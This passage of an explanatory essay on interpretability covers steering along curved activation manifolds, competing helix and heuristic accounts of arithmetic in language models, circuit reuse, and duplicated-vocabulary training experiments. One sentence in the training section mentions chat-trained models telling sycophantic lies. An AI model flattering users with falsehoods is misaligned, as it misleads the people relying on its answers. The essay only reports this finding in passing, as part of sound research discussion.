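Put the seven days evenly round a circle of radius 1. Neighbours are 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees apart, so Monday and Thursday are about 154.3 degrees apart. The midpoint of a straight line between two points separated by an angle $\varphi$ lies at a distance of $\cos(\varphi/2)$ from the centre. For Monday and Thursday, that is

$$\cos(77.1^\circ) \approx 0.22$$

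The point at 22 per cent of the normal radius barely encodes the day. A probe that scores Tuesday's own activation at 1 scores this point at only 0.20, compared with 0.90 for the point halfway along the curve.

Tuesday or Wednesday is also the closest day in direction for only 29 per cent of the straight line from Monday to Thursday, compared with 67 per cent of the curve. Throughout that stretch, the activation's distance from the circle's centre is at most 36 per cent of the radius. If later layers do not respond to weak signals, the output could jump directly from Monday to Thursday even though the circle is perfectly smooth.

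| Days apart | Midpoint of the straight line, as a share of the radius | Length of the curve divided by length of the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 1.38 |

If this explanation is right, straight steering should work almost as well as curved steering between neighbouring days, and should work worst between days three apart. The circle couldn't be the reason if straight steering failed just as badly between neighbours.

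Other concepts seem to follow this pattern. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured the ratio in the last column for a range of concepts and found that it varied widely. The paper's curved method had its clearest advantage where the ratio was high. *PersonaManifold* (2026) reports that straight and curved paths between two personas nearly coincide when the ratio is low. When it is high, the straight path crosses regions that contain no observed personas, and the model's behaviour becomes incoherent.

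### How much of the result the curve explains

The high correlations along the curves are partly a product of the method. If the activations for four answers were all exactly 1 unit from one another, the answers would have no order. But along a path drawn through them as A, B, C, D, B would be 1 unit from A, C would be 2 and D would be 3. If the outputs were also equally far apart, a path through them in the same order would give the same distances, and the correlation would be perfect. Wurgaft and colleagues supplied the known order for letters and ages. For weekdays and months, they took the order from the activations, so the circular order is a real finding.

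The two kinds of steering also differed in how much of the activation they replaced. Straight steering replaced all of it, while curved steering replaced only the 64 chosen dimensions and kept the rest of the prompt's activation. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) repeated the four tasks on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with both paths confined to the same 64 dimensions, and the advantage of curved steering almost disappeared. On its version of the score, the weekday task scored 0.1011 with the curve and 0.1014 with the straight line.

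For weekdays, this is weak evidence against the curve, because neither path steered well. The target day was the most likely word at the end of the path in only 29 per cent of pairs, and outputs that barely change tend to look natural. For months and ages, the right answer was the most likely output at the end of both paths in every pair, but the straight line still scored slightly better. Part of the original advantage therefore probably came from keeping more of the prompt's activation.

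The reverse experiment avoids this problem because its search began on a straight line within the same 64 dimensions. But the chosen outputs already passed through every day in order, so the search had to find activations for each day. A path that passes through separate clusters in order also lies close to a curve through their averages. The result confirms that the days' positions affect the output, but doesn't show that anything meaningful lies between them.

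Steering at an earlier layer shows those gaps more clearly. When Gupta and colleagues moved Llama 3.1 8B's layer 2 activation around the weekday circle at a constant speed, the output changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly between days. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response, probably because a change so close to the output affects the probabilities almost directly. The steps at layer 2 also appeared with the questions Wurgaft and colleagues had used. They became smaller but did not disappear when Gupta and colleagues removed the names of days from the possible outputs. Noise correction around each of the seven days could produce these steps.

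A concept with real intermediate values, such as a car's position, is a fairer test of continuity. Wurgaft and colleagues also trained a small video model on videos of a car in a valley. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly uphill, while steering along a straight path blurred it and then made it jump. These video frames are better evidence than the 0.99 correlation between the two curves, because the researchers calculated the "output" probabilities for that correlation from distances between activations.

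### What averaging can hide

Erratic steering may mean only that the activation has left a smooth, curved surface. Successful steering along a fitted curve can also mislead, because averaging may have hidden exceptions. Each weekday average in Wurgaft and colleagues' main experiment combined seven questions, one for each number of days added. The Wednesday average includes "What day is seven days after Wednesday?", which is unusual because the answer is the starting day. If the model handled that question separately and its activation lay a distance $D$ from the other six, the average would move by only $D/7$. The curve would still look smooth, and its fit would show no error because it passes exactly through every average.

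Pooled averages can hide structure that appears when they are split. When the researchers grouped questions to Llama 3.1 70B by whether they added 1–5, 6–10, 11–15 or 16–20 days, the single circle became a series of circles. The model was less certain about larger additions, but steering round the first three circles still moved through the days in order.

Testing an edge case therefore means steering it individually, without overwriting what makes it unusual. Inserting a point from the curve replaces the 64 dimensions in which activations vary most, and the exception may lie in those dimensions. A researcher could instead fit the curve $c$ to ordinary cases only and add just the movement along it to the edge case's own activation $h$:

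$$h' = h + c(u_2) - c(u_1)$$

Here $u_1$ is the position of the current answer on the curve and $u_2$ is the position of the target. The test should use edge cases that the model answers correctly, compare each with ordinary questions that have the same answer, and include an early or middle layer. The movements should also be short, because an uncertain case may lie on a smaller circle, where a long movement would miss the target even if the representation were smooth.

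If steering moves edge cases through the same answers as ordinary cases, at about the same strengths, they share the ordinary layout. If edge cases respond normally at first and then fail together at a similar distance, that suggests a border between regions. The best evidence for a separate piece would be edge cases that don't respond to steering along the ordinary curve, even over short distances, but do respond to steering along a curve fitted to other edge cases of the same kind.

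## Whether one mechanism handles every case of a task

An edge case can respond to steering along the ordinary curve even if a different part of the model works out its answer. To find out whether two cases share a mechanism, researchers have to identify the components that produce each answer, then disable them or swap their activity between cases. They have done this most thoroughly for arithmetic, where one rule covers every sum, so any fragmentation comes from the model and not from the task. Two groups studied some of the same models, but one describes a single method that uses circles and the other describes a large collection of separate patterns.

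### Addition with circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters add whole numbers from 0 to 99. In GPT-J, their main example, the activation for a number $a$ is roughly

$$h(a) \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\right]$$

with one cosine and one sine for each of the periods $T$ = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix $C$ places these nine numbers in activation space. The first is a position on a line, and each cosine and sine pair is a position on a circle that repeats every $T$ numbers. A line and a circle together make a helix, like a spiral staircase, so the researchers call the whole shape a helix.

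On each circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles. For 27 + 15:

| Period of the circle | Angle for 27 | Angle for 15 | Total | Information about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | It is even |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | It leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | It ends in 2 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 54° | 151.2° | It is about 42 |

The largest circle would be enough if the model could read it perfectly, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a small error would turn 42 into 41 or 43. Once the period-10 circle has fixed the last digit, the nearest alternatives are 32 and 52, which are 36 degrees away on the largest circle. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* gives this imprecision as a likely reason for the smaller circles. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly uses two pathways for addition, one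 for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit.

Kantamneni and Tegmark call the method the "Clock" algorithm. In GPT-J, it has four steps:

1. The model represents each number as a helix at that number's own token.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the final token.
3. Feed-forward blocks 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum.
4. Feed-forward blocks 19 to 27 read this helix and make the right number more likely.

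To test whether the model uses the helix, they gave it a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation with the fitted helix's value for the right number. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the right number's real activation. Using the nine directions in which the activations varied most raised it by 6.13, and using a polynomial curve raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

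Kantamneni and Tegmark don't know how the feed-forward blocks combine the two helices, which is the most important step in their account. They suspect the blocks use the identity $\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$, but could not isolate that calculation in the model. The helix also did worse than the nine general directions when the task was to divide by 5 and round down, multiply by 1.5, or solve $x - a = 0$. GPT-J's number representations change abruptly at 100, which Kantamneni and Tegmark interpret as a distinct representation for three-digit numbers. The helix may therefore be one smooth part of a representation that has several parts.

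### Addition with pattern detectors

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied all four basic operations, mainly in Llama 3 8B. They first looked for a circuit and measured its faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour that it reproduces when everything else is disabled:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

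Here $m$ measures how strongly the model favours the right answer. $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with only the circuit working normally, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component disabled. To disable a component, researchers usually replace its output with an average or with its output on a different prompt. A circuit that does as well as the full model scores 1, and one that does worse than the fully disabled model scores below 0.

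A circuit of a few attention heads and most of the feed-forward blocks had a faithfulness of 0.96. The researchers then examined individual neurons in these blocks. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. About 200 neurons in each of the last 16 layers, roughly 1.5 per cent of the total, were enough for high faithfulness.

Most of these neurons respond to a recognisable pattern. For 226 − 68, one neuron is active because the answer, 158, lies between 150 and 180, and it makes numbers in that range more likely. Others respond to an even first number, a particular remainder or two equal numbers. Together, neurons can identify an answer that none of them identifies alone. For 27 + 15, if one neuron made answers from 35 to 49 more likely and another did the same for answers ending in 2, only 42 would get support from both. Nikankin and colleagues matched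 91 per cent of the important neurons to such patterns, and call the method a "bag of heuristics", a combination of many memorised rules.

They then disabled all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points, and the fall was generally larger for problems that fitted the pattern. The model still answered many problems correctly because other patterns supported the same answers. When the researchers disabled neurons for several patterns that fitted a problem, accuracy fell much further than when they disabled the same number of neurons for patterns that didn't fit.

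In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, more neurons matched the sums the model got wrong, but their combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker. A model can therefore have patterns that cover a sum and still get it wrong. If unusual sums failed because the model had no pattern for them, fewer neurons should have matched the sums it got wrong.

### How far the two accounts conflict

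The two studies report similar-looking percentages that measure different things:

| | Helix account | Pattern account |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-J (main), Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B (main), Llama 3 70B, Pythia 6.9B, GPT-J |
| Problems | Addition from 0 to 99, with five further tasks for the helix | Four operations, with numbers up to 1,000 in Llama 3 8B |
| Main causal test | Replace activations with values from the helix formula | Disable the neurons for a pattern |
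| Important neurons | 1 per cent, enough to answer 80 per cent of prompts | About 1.5 per cent per layer, enough for high faithfulness |
| Share explained | Formula gives about 75 per cent of the performance of the real neurons | Circuit has a faithfulness of 0.96; 91 per cent of neurons fit a pattern |

The 0.96 comes from whole feed-forward blocks, so it would be equally high if those blocks used a helix. The 91 per cent is a share of neurons, not of the model's behaviour, and a neuron counts if its activity overlaps with a pattern by more than 60 per cent. The 75 per cent comes from a more direct test of the description, in which Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activity of 4,587 neurons with values calculated from their formula. Neither group tested the other's description on the same neurons. A bag of patterns is also hard to rule out, because enough patterns can describe any finite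 set of sums.

The same neuron could fit both accounts. Suppose a neuron reads one circle of the helix for a sum $s$ and becomes active when

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi(s - 42)}{T}\right) > 0.9$$

With $T = 10$, the cosine is 1 for sums ending in 2 and at most 0.81 for all others, so the neuron detects a last digit of 2. With $T = 100$, the cosine exceeds 0.9 for sums within 7 of 42, so the neuron detects answers from 35 to 49. These are the two pattern neurons in the earlier example, and both read the same helix. Sums above 100 could show whether the second neuron is a true range detector. If it reads only the period-100 circle, it would also be active from 135 to 149, unlike a true range detector.

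*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this reconciliation. It is the full study behind Goodfire's finding that Llama 3.1 8B adds six months to August by computing 8 + 6. It identifies 28 neurons at layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's feed-forward block, that add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. The neurons fall into separate clusters, one for each period, and each neuron writes its output to the same circle that its activity follows. Each neuron looks like a pattern detector on its own, but together they carry out the circle calculation.

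The researchers also copied the relevant part of the activation for "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem, and the model tended to answer 14. Across month questions, it gave either the expected sum or exactly 100 more in over 60 per cent of cases. A period-100 circle would produce this kind of error, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs to represent hundreds when it works with calendars. However, they had to amplify the circles tenfold to steer the answers, so later layers may also use other information.

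Most of the model's calendar errors within one cycle came from questions that run past the end of the cycle, such as two months after December. For longer questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the researchers copied its internal sum into an addition problem. The sum was correct in 63 per cent of these tests. In the October example, the model had reached 30 but failed to convert it to June. The shared mechanism had therefore worked on an unusual case, and the error came from a later step.

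### When the same problem comes in another form

Models often solve a problem in one format but fail on the same problem in another. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether this means each format has its own circuit. They gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, and ranked the important neurons separately for each format. The overlap between formats was greatest when they kept about the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and lower-ranked neurons were increasingly specific to one format.

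They then found calculations that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the errors in addition and subtraction. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activity in a shared circuit rather than from different circuits.

This is good evidence that different presentations of the task share a final stage, but weaker evidence that they share earlier ones. The neurons came from layer 16 onwards, where a probe can already decode the answer. Copying their activity would still repair the error if earlier layers handled word problems and symbols separately, then passed both results to the same neurons.

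### What multiplication errors suggest

A model's wrong answers can give clues to its method, even without access to its internals. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4 per cent right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1 per cent on average. Of the 3,542 wrong digits it wrote in the tens column, 92.7 per cent had the same parity (odd or even) as the right digit, compared with about 44 per cent expected by chance.

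The pattern changed in the largest columns, where most wrong digits were off by one. In the units column, wrong digits matched the correct digits in being odd or even 89.8 per cent of the time, but the chance level was 79.1 per cent because products are usually even. An earlier account of addition errors, in which noise pushes a carry over a boundary between digits, predicted multiplication errors less accurately than a flat average did.

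Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks parity (whether a digit is odd or even) more reliably than exact digits, which would fit a representation with several periods. But the tens digit's parity is not the parity of the whole number, so the helix's period-2 circle can't supply it directly. A circle with period 20 could, because the tens digit is even when the number's remainder after division by 20 is below 10. Feucht and colleagues found such a circle in Llama 3.1 8B, but Bolton and colleagues did not find the parity pattern in the Llama model they tested.

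A bag of patterns with reliable parity neurons would make the same errors, so the study doesn't distinguish between the two accounts. It is evidence against a simple table of stored products, which would not explain why wrong digits keep the right parity. The effect was much weaker in two other Qwen models, at 69.5 and 67.9 per cent, and absent from a Gemma model. The models may use different methods, or the less accurate ones may have been close to guessing. Bolton and colleagues have not yet tested any of this on a model's internals.

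### Trying one variant's circuit on another

Arithmetic may be unusually uniform. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao looked for a shared mechanism in four tasks:

- addition
- continuing a repeated sequence
- working out who received something, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to"
- entity binding, which means remembering which object goes with which container, so that after reading about a key in one box and a rose in another, the model can name the object in either box

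They wrote 32 variants of these tasks, changing the sentence structure, complexity or subject matter. For each variant, they scored every connection between components by its effect on the answer, averaged the scores over 600 prompts, and kept the top 5 per cent of connections as that variant's circuit. They then tested each circuit on other variants of the same task, using GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They counted a transfer as a failure if the transferred circuit was less faithful than the new variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

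| Task | Transfer in both directions | In one direction | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who received something | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total, out of 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In the most striking case, a circuit that Qwen2.5 7B used for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. This is close to what the fragmented view predicts, because the circuit transferred poorly even though the rule is the same for every position. But both transfer and the overlap between circuits declined gradually with distance. Eight unrelated circuits would transfer equally badly to near and distant positions, so the result looks more like a mechanism that changes gradually along the list.

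The totals also depend heavily on entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs. A one-way transfer doesn't require two mechanisms. A circuit for sums with carrying might also handle sums without it, while the simpler circuit would fail on the harder sums. In 129 of the pairs, at least one circuit worked on the other variant. The other seven are the clearest evidence of separate mechanisms.

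### How averaging can hide a second mechanism

A circuit with high faithfulness may still combine two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed equal numbers of addition and entity-binding prompts and searched for one circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. The circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as the separate circuits for each task achieved on their own tasks. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. The search had combined these two circuits. Of the connections in the mixed circuit, 28 per cent belonged to both separate circuits, 15 per cent only to the addition circuit, 55 per cent only to the entity-binding circuit, and 2 per cent to neither.

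A search that keeps only the connections with the highest average scores could miss a second mechanism that handles rare cases. Suppose a connection scores 1 on the 1 per cent of prompts that depend on it and 0 on the rest. Its average is 0.01, so it ranks below a connection that scores 0.05 on every prompt. Leaving out the mechanism for the rare cases would barely change faithfulness over the whole dataset.

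Rai and colleagues' remedy, data-driven circuit discovery, groups the prompts before averaging. Their version groups prompts for which the same connections have high scores, then runs an ordinary circuit search on each group. Without any labels for the variants, this produced groups whose circuits worked on different sets of prompts. The researchers treat the groups as hypotheses to test, not as proven mechanisms. Finding edge cases would also require enough unusual prompts to form a group, which a random sample of text probably wouldn't provide.

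### How much of a circuit recurs from one example to the next

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits for individual examples of six tasks, including addition and school science questions, in five models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples, the circuit was the 10 per cent of units with the highest scores. The task's circuit was the set of units that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. The reuse score is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.

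Median reuse was 88.6 per cent when the units were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, but 3.9 per cent when they were individual neurons.

High reuse of large components is weak evidence for a shared task mechanism. Disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than disabling other tasks' circuits. These circuits consist largely of the same feed-forward blocks, which seem to matter for almost everything. Neuron circuits were much more specific, since disabling a task's own neurons did far more damage to that task than disabling another task's neurons.

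Low reuse of neurons is equally weak evidence for fragmentation. If the ten last digits are equally common, a neuron for sums ending in 2 is useful in about a tenth of additions, so neither it nor the neurons for other last digits would reach the cut-off of half the examples. Reuse could therefore be close to zero even if the model handled every sum the same way. A fairer test would be whether the active neurons change predictably with the numbers being added.

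The result also depends on the scoring method. Li and Subramani estimated each component's importance with two methods, and the circuits the two methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on average (the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either). With one of the methods, circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, by 0.56 on average. A researcher who used one method for ordinary cases and the other for edge cases could easily mistake the change of method for a change of mechanism.

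Li and Subramani also followed OLMo 2 1B through pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses general text. Reuse peaked within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined. The model may have split tasks into more pieces as it learned, or it may have developed more specialised neurons within a common method, and the reuse score can't distinguish between the two.

### Different circuits that do the same computation

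Different circuits can perform the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a copying task. The prompt contains five words, a target word, ten distracting words and the first five words again, and the model has to predict the target. The rule is the same whether the words are common or rare. The researchers divided words into four bands by their frequency in the training data, added a mixed condition, and ran three separate circuit searches for each condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

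In the largest model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.366, while circuits from separate searches within the same band overlapped by only 0.385. Most of the difference between bands therefore came from the search itself, which may keep any of several connections that can do the same job. The low overlap between bands is weak evidence of separate mechanisms for common and rare words.

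To find out whether the circuits did the same thing, the researchers used four tests:

1. They tried each circuit on the other bands, and most worked well.
2. They started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 points on the band the added connections came from and by 73.3 points on other bands.
3. They kept only the connections found in at least three of the five conditions. In the four larger models, these recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.
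4. They swapped activations between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activation at least 94 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as with swaps inside one band.

The second and third tests are the strongest evidence for a shared mechanism. The swaps worked best late in the models, at layer 21 of 24 in the largest, where the activation may already contain the answer. Two different mechanisms could pass the swap test if they stored their answers in the same format.

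The researchers also confirmed that their methods could detect two mechanisms when a network had them. They trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to recall an answer from a memorised table after another. In six of these networks, disabling different components damaged each skill separately. The circuits for the two skills had an average overlap of 0.211, and adding the connections specific to one skill didn't help the other.

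A circuit found on ordinary cases could also seem to handle edge cases because the test restores connections the circuit lacks. Many studies keep every outgoing connection from any component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. For the circuit made of connections common to all five conditions, this raised accuracy by up to 85 points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

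These results weaken the case for treating the 86 one-way transfers as evidence of separate mechanisms. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for less common words were 92.1 per cent accurate on more common words, but only 71.7 per cent in the other direction. Rai and colleagues' test might well count that as a one-way transfer. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to circuit size, because the circuits for less common words kept more connections, including most of those in the circuits for more common words. Rai and colleagues allowed for noise in the test prompts, but measuring noise in the circuits themselves would require repeated searches. The fall from 0.93 to 0.27 is much harder to explain this way.

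Copying is also an easy case for a shared mechanism, because the same rule applies to rare and common words. The main comparison left out the rarest band of words because it had too few suitable ones. The tests could also have missed very small differences, or differences between token positions or inside a component. The model's prediction did settle later for rarer words, at 78 to 90 per cent of the way through its layers, compared with 61 to 72 per cent for common words. A researcher who compared them at a single middle layer could mistake this delay for a separate mechanism.

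### The level at which to compare cases

The opposite mistake is also possible, because the same components can do different jobs. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models three facts about which points in a small network were connected, followed by an instruction to report one of the facts. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B, they kept the written instruction the same but changed an early activation so that the model reported a different fact. The same attention heads then responded to the new fact, and their effects on later components changed too, but a list of important heads would have been the same in both cases.

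A better way to tell whether two cases share a mechanism is therefore to compare the intermediate quantities the model computes and how it uses them. Comparing lists of components doesn't settle the question, whether or not the lists match. Feucht and colleagues made this kind of comparison by moving a sum from a calendar question into an addition problem and predicting the answer. Such a test requires a hypothesis about the quantity, a swap made before the final answer appears, and swaps between ordinary cases as a control.

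For leap years, one such quantity is whether the year is divisible by 100. If a researcher moved only that information from the run for 1900 into the run for 1896, a model with a general rule should stop calling 1896 a leap year. The reverse swap should make it call 1900 a leap year. A model that had memorised 1900 as an exception might answer correctly for both years without a swap, but there would be no reason to expect it to pass this test.

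## Whether training and scale join the pieces

A model that has memorised 1900 as an exception might still learn the general rule if it trained for longer or on more text. Supporters of the Platonic representation hypothesis would expect it to, but Kumar and colleagues suspect that a model can still handle the same concept in more than one separate way.

Several findings about training seem to support the view of Kumar and colleagues. Borders between stable regions sharpen as models train and grow, circuit reuse in OLMo 2 1B fell after an early peak, and chat training may have moved sycophantic lies away from other falsehoods. Other findings suggest that the pieces merge. Claude 3 Sonnet's signal for the Golden Gate Bridge responds to several languages, and in 2017 Johnson and colleagues at Google found that a shared translation system could sometimes translate between languages that were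 never paired in its training data. But none of this work follows two known copies of the same material through training to see whether they merge.

### The same text in several vocabularies

Howe and Wingate ran that experiment. They define compartmentalization as a model's failure to recognise that different presentations of the same thing are related. With $c$ presentations, the model may learn the same structure up to $c$ times.

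To create presentations with identical content, they copied the model's vocabulary. The $V$ tokens of an ordinary vocabulary are numbered from 0 to $V-1$, and token $t$ becomes $jV + t$ in copy $j$. With $V$ = 16,384, token 500 in the first copy is token 16,884 in the second. Each copy encodes an equal share of the training text, and every token starts with its own random embedding, so nothing marks tokens 500 and 16,884 as the same word.

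They trained models with 1.1 million to about 1 billion parameters on roughly 131 billion tokens of web text, far more than models of these sizes usually get. At all six sizes, the final loss rose with the number of vocabularies. In one setting, a model with 41.9 million parameters needed five times as many steps to reach the same loss with eight vocabularies as with one. If learning in one vocabulary did not help with the others, we would expect it to need about eight times as many, because each vocabulary gets an eighth of the text. The lower figure may mean that the model shared some learning between vocabularies, or only that it learned more per token from smaller batches.

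More parameters didn't remove the penalty. With two vocabularies, the loss was about 0.15 nats higher than with one in a model of 14.7 million parameters, and at least as much higher in the model of about 1 billion. (A nat is a unit of loss. An increase of 0.15 makes the probability the model typically gives the right next token about 14 per cent lower.)

A model that shared everything would pay no penalty, and Howe and Wingate showed in two ways that such a solution exists:

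- They gave every copy of a word the same embedding at the start of training and let the copies drift apart afterwards. The model learned as efficiently as one with a single vocabulary.
- They trained a model with one vocabulary, then duplicated its embeddings and the matching output weights. The loss jumped, but it returned to its old level within 2 per cent of the original number of steps, even with eight vocabularies.

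As with the trained skull network, a better solution existed, but ordinary training didn't reach it. The failure is easier to interpret here because the successful and unsuccessful runs differ only in their starting embeddings.

### Learning to translate without merging

Howe and Wingate tested whether translations would connect the copies by replacing part of the training text with pairs in which the same passage appears first in one vocabulary and then in another. The models soon predicted the second half of each pair almost perfectly, but for most numbers of vocabularies, training on the pairs barely changed how well they predicted ordinary text.

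A model can translate in this setting without understanding, because the two versions match token for token. It can find the corresponding token in the first half and look up its partner. It could do this while still keeping a separate store of knowledge about English for each vocabulary.

With eight vocabularies, the pairs did help, but only when they made up a large share of the data. In the model with about 1 billion parameters, the penalty was 0.35 to 0.44 nats when pairs made up a quarter of the data or less, and 0.19 to 0.24 nats when they made up half or more. With only two vocabularies, the penalty grew from 0.15 to 0.24 nats as the share of pairs increased, perhaps because each pair contains only half as much new text.

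Two other interventions worked better with more vocabularies. In a small model, weight decay, which discourages large parameters, lowered the number of vocabularies at which translation began to help from eight to six, but made no difference with five. An extra training objective that pulled together the activations for the same passage in two vocabularies removed none of the penalty with two vocabularies, about 26 per cent with four, about 83 per cent with six and about 84 per cent with eight.

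Howe and Wingate have no definite explanation for the threshold. It would fit Prieto and colleagues' account, in which related concepts share structure when a network is short of room, because eight copies take up more room than two. If this explanation is right, a model would be least likely to merge separate treatments when there are only two, as is usual for a rule and its edge cases.

Merging doesn't always show up in the geometry of activations. Weight decay lowered the loss of the model with six vocabularies nearly to that of the best models with eight, but the similarity between its middle-layer activations for the same passage in different vocabularies showed no clear trend. A researcher who measured only the angle between activations could have missed the improvement.

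### Two languages and two formats

Natural text gives a model many more clues than these copied vocabularies do. English and French share names, numerals and parts of words, and people mix the two languages on the same page. Disjoint vocabularies remove all such connections, so Howe and Wingate call their set-up a worst case.

They propose using it to measure how much a model shares between two presentations of natural data. A researcher trains one model on a single presentation, a second on both with an ordinary vocabulary, and a third on both with disjoint vocabularies. The second model shares a great deal between presentations if it performs like the first, and little if it performs like the third.

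Howe and Wingate compared ordinary bilingual models with models that had disjoint vocabularies for the two languages. They used English and Chinese Wikipedia, with 767 million tokens of each, and models of 87 to 620 million parameters. The ordinary models did only slightly better, and their advantage shrank during training. But English and Chinese share few tokens, so the two conditions were already similar. A pair such as English and German would be more informative. The larger models were also increasingly undertrained, and Howe and Wingate make no claim about greater scale.

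Their second case used facts about 15,000 invented people. Each fact appeared in a short biography, in a question with its answer, or in both formats, with ten phrasings in each format. A model of 35 million parameters recalled 83.8 per cent of the facts in biography form after training on biographies alone. After training on both formats, it recalled 51.5 per cent in biography form when the formats had disjoint vocabularies, but only 18.8 per cent when they shared one ordinary vocabulary, although recall in question form was then nearly perfect. Sharing a vocabulary therefore gave worse recall of the biographies than separating the formats, though the second vocabulary also adds parameters, which may account for part of the difference.

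These experiments make it hard to argue that training automatically merges duplicates. They are less informative about edge cases, which usually aren't new versions of something the model has already learned. The year 1900 shares its tokens and most of its contexts with other years, so a model has plenty of evidence that it belongs with them, but lacks practice with the one way in which it differs. Disjoint vocabularies are more like the case of a fact that a model has seen in only one language or one kind of document during training.

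### The curvature of the loss

Another approach is to examine a trained model's weights. To separate the widely used ones from the specialised ones, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, measured how the loss responds to changes in them. Close to a minimum, a small change $\delta$ in the weights $w$ raises the loss $L$ by

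$$L(w+\delta) - L(w) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

The matrix $H$ holds the loss curvature. If the curvature is large in some direction, changing the weights slightly in that direction raises the loss a lot.

Loss curvature differs from the curvature of an activation manifold, which describes how activations for different inputs are arranged while the weights stay fixed. Take a model with one weight, whose activation for an input $x$ is $wx$ and whose loss is $(wx - y)^2$. Its activations lie on a straight line, which has no curvature, but its loss curvature is $2x^2$, which can be arbitrarily large. Loss curvature therefore doesn't indicate whether a representation is curved or flat.

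Nobody can calculate $H$ in full for a large model. A single weight matrix with 4,000 rows and 10,000 columns has 40 million weights, and a table with an entry for every pair of them would need 1.6 quadrillion entries. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. For a feed-forward weight matrix $W$ in OLMo 2 7B, it works as follows:

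1. They ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model and recorded the activation $a$ that entered $W$ at each token.
2. They drew a next token from the model's own predictions and calculated the gradient $g$, which gives the change in the loss for a small change in each output of $W$.
3. They averaged the products of the entries of $a$ with one another, and did the same for $g$. This gives two much smaller tables, $A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$ and $G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$.
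4. They approximated the curvature for $W$ by combining the two tables, $H_W \approx G \otimes A$. This treats the activations and gradients as if they varied independently.
5. They found the main directions $v_j$ of $A$, with strengths $\mu_j$, and the main directions $u_i$ of $G$, with strengths $\lambda_i$. Each pair defines a component of the weights, $u_i v_j^\top$, whose curvature is $\lambda_i\mu_j$.
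6. They ranked the components by curvature, kept the highest until these accounted for 60 per cent of the total, and deleted the rest.

For example, if the strengths are 9 and 1 for $G$ and 4 and 1 for $A$, the four components have curvatures of 36, 9, 4 and 1. The first already accounts for 72 per cent of the total, so the procedure would delete the other three.

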